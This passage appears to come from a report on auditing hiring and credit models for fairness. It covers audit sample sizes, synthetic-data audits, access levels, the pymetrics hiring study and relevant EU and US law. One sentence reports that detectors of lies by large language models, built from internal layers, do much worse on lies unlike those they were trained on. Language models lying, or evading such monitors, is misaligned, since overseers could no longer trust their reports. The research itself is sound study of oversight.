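Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, measured how much fairer predictions could be made with little loss of accuracy in three standard datasets. They estimated the most accurate predictions possible, then changed the least certain ones to bring the groups' rates of favourable predictions together. Removing the whole difference between these rates lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point in the German credit data and a large set of health records, and by slightly more than two points in the US census extract. These figures show what is possible in principle, since Dai and colleagues allowed any set of predictions, including some that no ordinary training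 method would produce. They also sampled at random from all the sets of predictions that were nearly as accurate. A typical set was far less fair than the fairest, so a developer who looks only at accuracy is unlikely to get a fair model by chance.

The same data and training program can produce different models. Training usually involves random choices, such as the order of the records, that depend on a number called the seed. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech recognition model six times on the same 460 hours of recordings, changing only the seed. For Black speakers, the group the model served worst, the share of words it got wrong varied by 4.68 percentage points across the six runs.

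The usual check, which tests models on new recordings similar to the training data, would not have revealed this, because the six models' error rates differed by only 0.04 points. On a more varied public collection they differed by 8.57 points, and the model that had done best on the familiar kind of recording did worst. Training on 960 hours of more varied speech reduced the differences between runs but did not eliminate them. An auditor who obtained a company's data and code and trained a copy could therefore get a model that treats groups differently from the company's.

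A dataset can limit disparate impact in every model that uses it only if its features reveal almost nothing about group membership, which is the condition for Feldman and colleagues' certificate. Few real datasets meet this condition, and the auditor would also have to know that the model receives no other information.

### Fair results from biased data

A model can also give equal results even if its training data are badly biased. Suppose a vendor trains a scoring model on the untreated hiring records, then sets a lower cut-off for women so that 60% of each sex pass. An auditor who sees only acceptances and rejections will find no disparity. The records still have a gap of 40 points, and the scores still rank women too low if the old decisions were unfair to them. This matters if the vendor later sells the scores without the cut-offs or trains its next model on the same records.

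Casper and colleagues warn that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its reasoning remains biased. A label that measures the wrong thing is particularly hard to detect from outside. Obermeyer and colleagues could show that health care costs were a poor measure of patients' need for care only because they also had the patients' medical records.

In another common test, an auditor sends the model the same application twice and changes only the applicant's sex. This can detect a model that uses sex directly. But the rule that rejects everyone who applies for a job in education gives the same result both times, so it would pass the test despite a gap of 60 points between men and women. To detect proxies, an auditor has to compare groups of men and women whose applications differ in the ways that real applications do.

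### How many queries a test needs

Comparing groups requires a sample, and chance affects which people are in it. If the auditor draws men and women at random from the right population, the usual 95% margin of error for the parity difference is:

margin = 1.96 × √[ men's rate × (1 − men's rate) ÷ number of men + women's rate × (1 − women's rate) ÷ number of women ]

With 1,000 queries per group and acceptance rates near 20%, the square root is about 1.8 percentage points and the margin is about 3.5. The next table shows how precision improves with more queries. The last column gives the range that would contain about 95% of the measured ratios if the model really accepted 20% of both groups:

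| Queries per group | Margin on the parity difference | Measured impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 points | 0.57 to 1.74 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 points | 0.84 to 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 1.1 points | 0.95 to 1.06 |

Ten times as many queries make the result only about three times as precise. The auditor needs roughly 12,300 queries per group to bring the margin of error down to one percentage point. The queries also have to describe different people, because sending one résumé a thousand times shows only how the model treats that résumé.

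Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 applications from each sex and the model accepts 20% of the men and 16% of the women. The impact ratio is 0.8, exactly the threshold in the 80% rule, but the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.66 to 0.97, so the auditor can't tell whether the disparity is serious or trivial. Estimates for small subgroups are even less precise. If the auditor divides 1,000 applications evenly among 40 combinations of sex, ethnicity and age, each group has 25 people, and the margin of error for the difference between two groups' acceptance rates is about 22 percentage points.

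These margins don't include differences between training runs. If the vendor retrains its model every month, an exact result for March may not hold in April.

The auditor must also decide what to presume when the evidence is weak. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical test and show that this decision affects how much data a company will want to provide. Suppose a regulator tolerates a gap of up to 5 percentage points between two groups' acceptance rates, which are near 20%. If the regulator presumes that the company complies, it can object only when the data clearly show a larger gap. With 100 people per group, the measured gap would have to be about 14 points, so a company that exceeds the limit benefits from providing few records.

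If the regulator presumes that the company does not comply, the company has to show that its gap is below 5 points. A measured gap of 2 points would be enough to show this with 1,000 people per group, because the one-sided 95% upper limit is 4.9 points. With 100 people per group, the upper limit is 11.3 points, so the company would need to provide more records. This presumption suits a regulator that depends on the company for its evidence.

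Analysts can also get different results from the same model. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) cites earlier work in which choices about design and evaluation gave one model very different fairness scores. It is sensible to decide which groups to compare, which measure to use and which records to leave out before sending any queries.

### When the auditor tests the wrong people

Running more queries doesn't correct for a sample drawn from the wrong population. Suppose a lender's model approves everyone with a degree and no one else. Half the men and half the women who apply to the lender have degrees, so the model approves both groups at the same rate. An auditor who uses a sample from another region, where 60% of men and 40% of women have degrees, will find a 20-point gap in approval rates. A larger sample from that region would make the auditor more confident in the 20-point figure,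 which would still be wrong for the lender's applicants.

*P2NIA* (Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues, 2025) tests how wrong an outside audit can be when the auditor uses data from a different population. The audited model was trained on Californian census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, and its true parity difference between men and women was about 1 point. When a simulated auditor used another state's data, the estimates of this difference were wrong by about 13 points on average. Data from six states, including Nebraska and Utah, would have led the auditor to a wrong conclusion about the model. The paper also proves that the error can be as large as the total variation distance between the two populations.

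They propose that the company solve the problem by releasing a private synthetic dataset. The procedure works as follows:

1. The auditor tells the company which protected attribute to include and how many records to provide.
2. The company runs its model on its own records and adds the predictions to them.
3. It produces an altered or artificial version of these records that protects the people in them.
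4. The auditor receives this version and calculates the disparity, without sending the model any queries.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tried three ways to carry out the third step. In the simplest, the company changes each entry at random with a known probability. For example, it might reverse each person's sex and each decision independently, each with a probability of 25%. If the model accepts 40% of men and 20% of women, and the groups are the same size, the released data will show a gap of 5 points instead of 20. The auditor knows the probabilities and can correct for this by multiplying the gap by four. But this also multiplies the random error by four, and the auditor would need nearly 20 times as many records for the same precision.

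The other two methods add noise to counts of how often certain combinations of values occur, then generate artificial records that match the noisy counts. The company preserves the combinations of protected attribute, true outcome and prediction because these determine the parity difference and equalized odds.

In experiments on two census datasets, the estimates from the released data were generally much more accurate than those from ordinary black-box queries. However, the simulated black-box auditor had unusually poor information. It chose each attribute independently, with every possible value equally likely, so its queries could describe 17-year-olds with doctorates. An auditor with decent public statistics would do better.

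The main results also used weak privacy protection. Differential privacy measures protection with a number called ε, where lower values mean stronger protection, and the researchers set it to 10. By their formula, the simplest method would change about one in 22,000 yes-or-no entries at that setting. Stronger protection made the estimates less accurate, and two of the methods gave unstable results at intermediate settings on the newer census data.

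The proposal is most useful when a company is willing to cooperate but can't legally or safely show its customers' records. It also gives the auditor true outcomes, which black-box queries don't provide. But the auditor has to rely on the company to produce the dataset honestly, and audited companies may supply evidence that doesn't represent how their systems treat real people.

### How much access an audit needs

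Cen and Alur argue that auditors should have at least black-box access, because it provides evidence about the actual model without exposing the company's code or data. Casper and colleagues consider black-box access insufficient for a rigorous audit. A newer study suggests that whether it is enough depends on what the auditor wants to find out.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) jointly varied how much of the model the auditor could see, how many queries the auditor could make, and how much computing power the analysis could use. For the first task, they trained 1,650 small neural networks with different parity differences. They then trained another network, as the auditor, to estimate each one's parity difference using between 4 and 100 queries.

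More computing power reduced the average error by 2 to 10 percentage points. More queries reduced it by 4 to 10 points when the auditor's network was fairly large. Seeing the model's internals reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. This small gain makes sense because a parity difference is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs contain the information needed to estimate it.

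By contrast, an auditor that saw only the reported decision did no better than chance at detecting whether a company had reported the model's real response. Its AUC stayed at about 0.5, however many queries it made or however much computing power it had. The AUC rose by 0.08 on average when the auditor could also see the model's raw score, and rose further when it could see internal layers. In a third task, detecting lies by large language models, most of the benefit came from seeing a single internal layer. But detectors that were almost perfect on the kind of lie they were trained on did much worse on other kinds.

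The fairness test was much simpler than a real audit. Each model had only five inputs, all the data were artificial, and the auditor's network learned from more than a thousand models whose true disparities were known. A real auditor has no such collection for a commercial hiring system. Still, a company that refuses to reveal its model's weights could offer many more queries instead. That would work for someone who only has to calculate acceptance rates, but not for a regulator who doubts that the answers are genuine.

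### A hiring company that shared its records

Outsiders rarely get to study a commercial hiring system in use. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Stanford University, is an exception. It uses records obtained from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games designed to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thinking. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

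For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in its own database. The model scored each applicant, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as a recommendation. The games contain no names, addresses or other obvious proxies, and pymetrics aimed to remove bias from every model before using it. An earlier study, which pymetrics funded, had inspected seven of the models and found that training did constrain them to avoid adverse impact.

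Across all applications, the company's models seemed to pass the 80% rule:

| Group | Share recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 56.8% | 0.97 |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 |

Bommasani and colleagues then examined each position separately. They counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant, and they corrected for the false alarms that hundreds of tests would produce. Among positions with enough applicants to test, 10.6% had adverse impact against Black applicants and 5.3% against Asian applicants. These positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants and 14.7% of those from Asian applicants. If the models had recommended both groups at the same rate as the most successful group for each of these positions, about 11,500 more applications from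 Black people and 29,300 more from Asian people would have succeeded.

Combining the positions hid these disparities because a low ratio for one position can cancel out a high one for another. Bommasani and colleagues compare this to recommending only men as doctors and only women as nurses, which could give both sexes the same overall rate. According to Mondaq's *New Stanford Study Reveals Bias in AI Hiring Tools*, American courts also examine disparate impact position by position.

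The study doesn't explain why models built to avoid adverse impact still produced it. The applicants for a position may have differed from the people on whom pymetrics had checked its model. If so, the fourth premise of the argument for treating the data was false, even though the company controlled both its data and its training.

The researchers also examined what happens when many employers use the same vendor, which no single employer could learn from its own records. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any of them, more than would be expected if the decisions had been independent. In a simulation, applicants had to apply to 25 positions to bring their risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

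Even this much access left questions open. About 60% of applicants had not stated their race, so the study probably underestimates how many were affected. Bommasani and colleagues also had no measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs and couldn't see how pymetrics developed its models. They therefore couldn't say whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers equally well, a question that can decide a lawsuit.

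Pymetrics gave the researchers access voluntarily, under an agreement that ended in December 2025. The agreement prevented pymetrics from editing or vetoing the research, but it also required the researchers to keep some information about the company secret. The researchers worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data. They suggest that legislators consider requiring access for researchers, as the EU's Digital Services Act already does for very large online platforms.

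### What the law makes visible, and to whom

Existing laws reveal different parts of a system to different people:

| Law | What becomes visible | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | How the developer checked its datasets for bias and, on request, the datasets | Regulators |
| EU AI Act, summary of training content | A broad description of the data behind a general-purpose model | Everyone |
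| New York City's Local Law 144 | Selection rates and impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity | Everyone |
| American discrimination lawsuits | Records, and sometimes details of the software, that a court orders the company to hand over | The two sides and their experts |

Article 10 comes closest to requiring the checks described in earlier sections. It applies to "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring and assessing people's credit. As adopted in 2024, it requires developers to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate measures against them. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people the system will be used on.

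Developers often can't check for bias because they don't know who belongs to which group, and European data protection law generally restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion and health. Article 10 of the EU AI Act created an exception for finding and correcting bias. Developers may use sensitive data for this purpose only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and they must protect the data and delete them afterwards. An amendment in July 2026 extended the legal basis for this processing, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Sex and age are not specially protected categories, so developers can check for gaps between men and women under the ordinary rules.

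The same amendment postponed the duties. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the high-risk rules were due to begin. National Law Review gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and credit. Until then, a vendor of screening software in Europe has no duty under Article 10 to examine its data for bias, although discrimination law still applies.

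When the rules apply, most of the results will remain private. Developers of hiring and credit systems normally assess their own compliance. They keep the technical documentation for regulators, who can also demand the datasets. Employers will receive instructions with some information about the system's performance. They will have to tell applicants that they use such a system, but applicants will have no right to inspect its training data. A regulator that obtains the data should still test the finished model, because equally accurate models trained on the same records can treat people very differently.

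Applicants and journalists can read the public summary of training content, but it would seldom help them investigate a hiring decision. The summary is required only for general-purpose models, so a vendor that trains a small model on past applicants' records doesn't have to publish one. If the vendor built its software on a large language model, that model's summary is too general to reveal bias in the corpus.

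New York City's law requires audits of outcomes instead of training data. Since 2023, employers have been allowed to use an automated tool for hiring or promotion in the city only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. They must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor compares selection rates or scores by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but the law sets no minimum impact ratio.

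The audit normally uses records of how employers have used the tool, and can use test data if there are too few records. Auditors aren't allowed to guess anyone's race or sex, so people who didn't state theirs are left out of the comparison. This avoids errors from guessing, but it can leave very small groups. Cen and Alur note that the rules require enough data to give a "statistically significant" result but don't specify which presumption to test. If a tool treats groups equally, no amount of data will produce a significant difference.

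A vendor can also combine records from several employers for the audit. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the auditor in the city's example appears to merge all the records before calculating the ratios. An audit of pymetrics done this way could have found a ratio above 0.8 for every racial group and missed the positions with adverse impact. The same researchers cite evidence that employers have considerable discretion in deciding whether the law covers them, so outsiders can learn little from the absence of a published audit.

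Federal law in the United States doesn't require employers to publish such figures, so outsiders have depended on investigations and lawsuits. Investigations are becoming less likely. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules, and the Justice Department's opinion of June 2026 and the EEOC's plan to withdraw its guidelines go further. Private lawsuits remain possible, and the applicants suing Workday may learn more about its software through the court than they would from any published audit. But plaintiffs need grounds for a case before a court will order a company to disclose anything, and the most useful evidence is often in the records the company hasn't yet disclosed.

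An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, effective January 2026, forbids employers to use AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating against protected groups. It bans using zip codes as a proxy for those groups and requires employers to tell people when they use AI for decisions such as hiring. In California, regulations that took effect in October 2025 apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated decisions and require employers to keep the related data for four years. Employers don't have to make the data public, but they should still have it if a state investigator or a court demands it.
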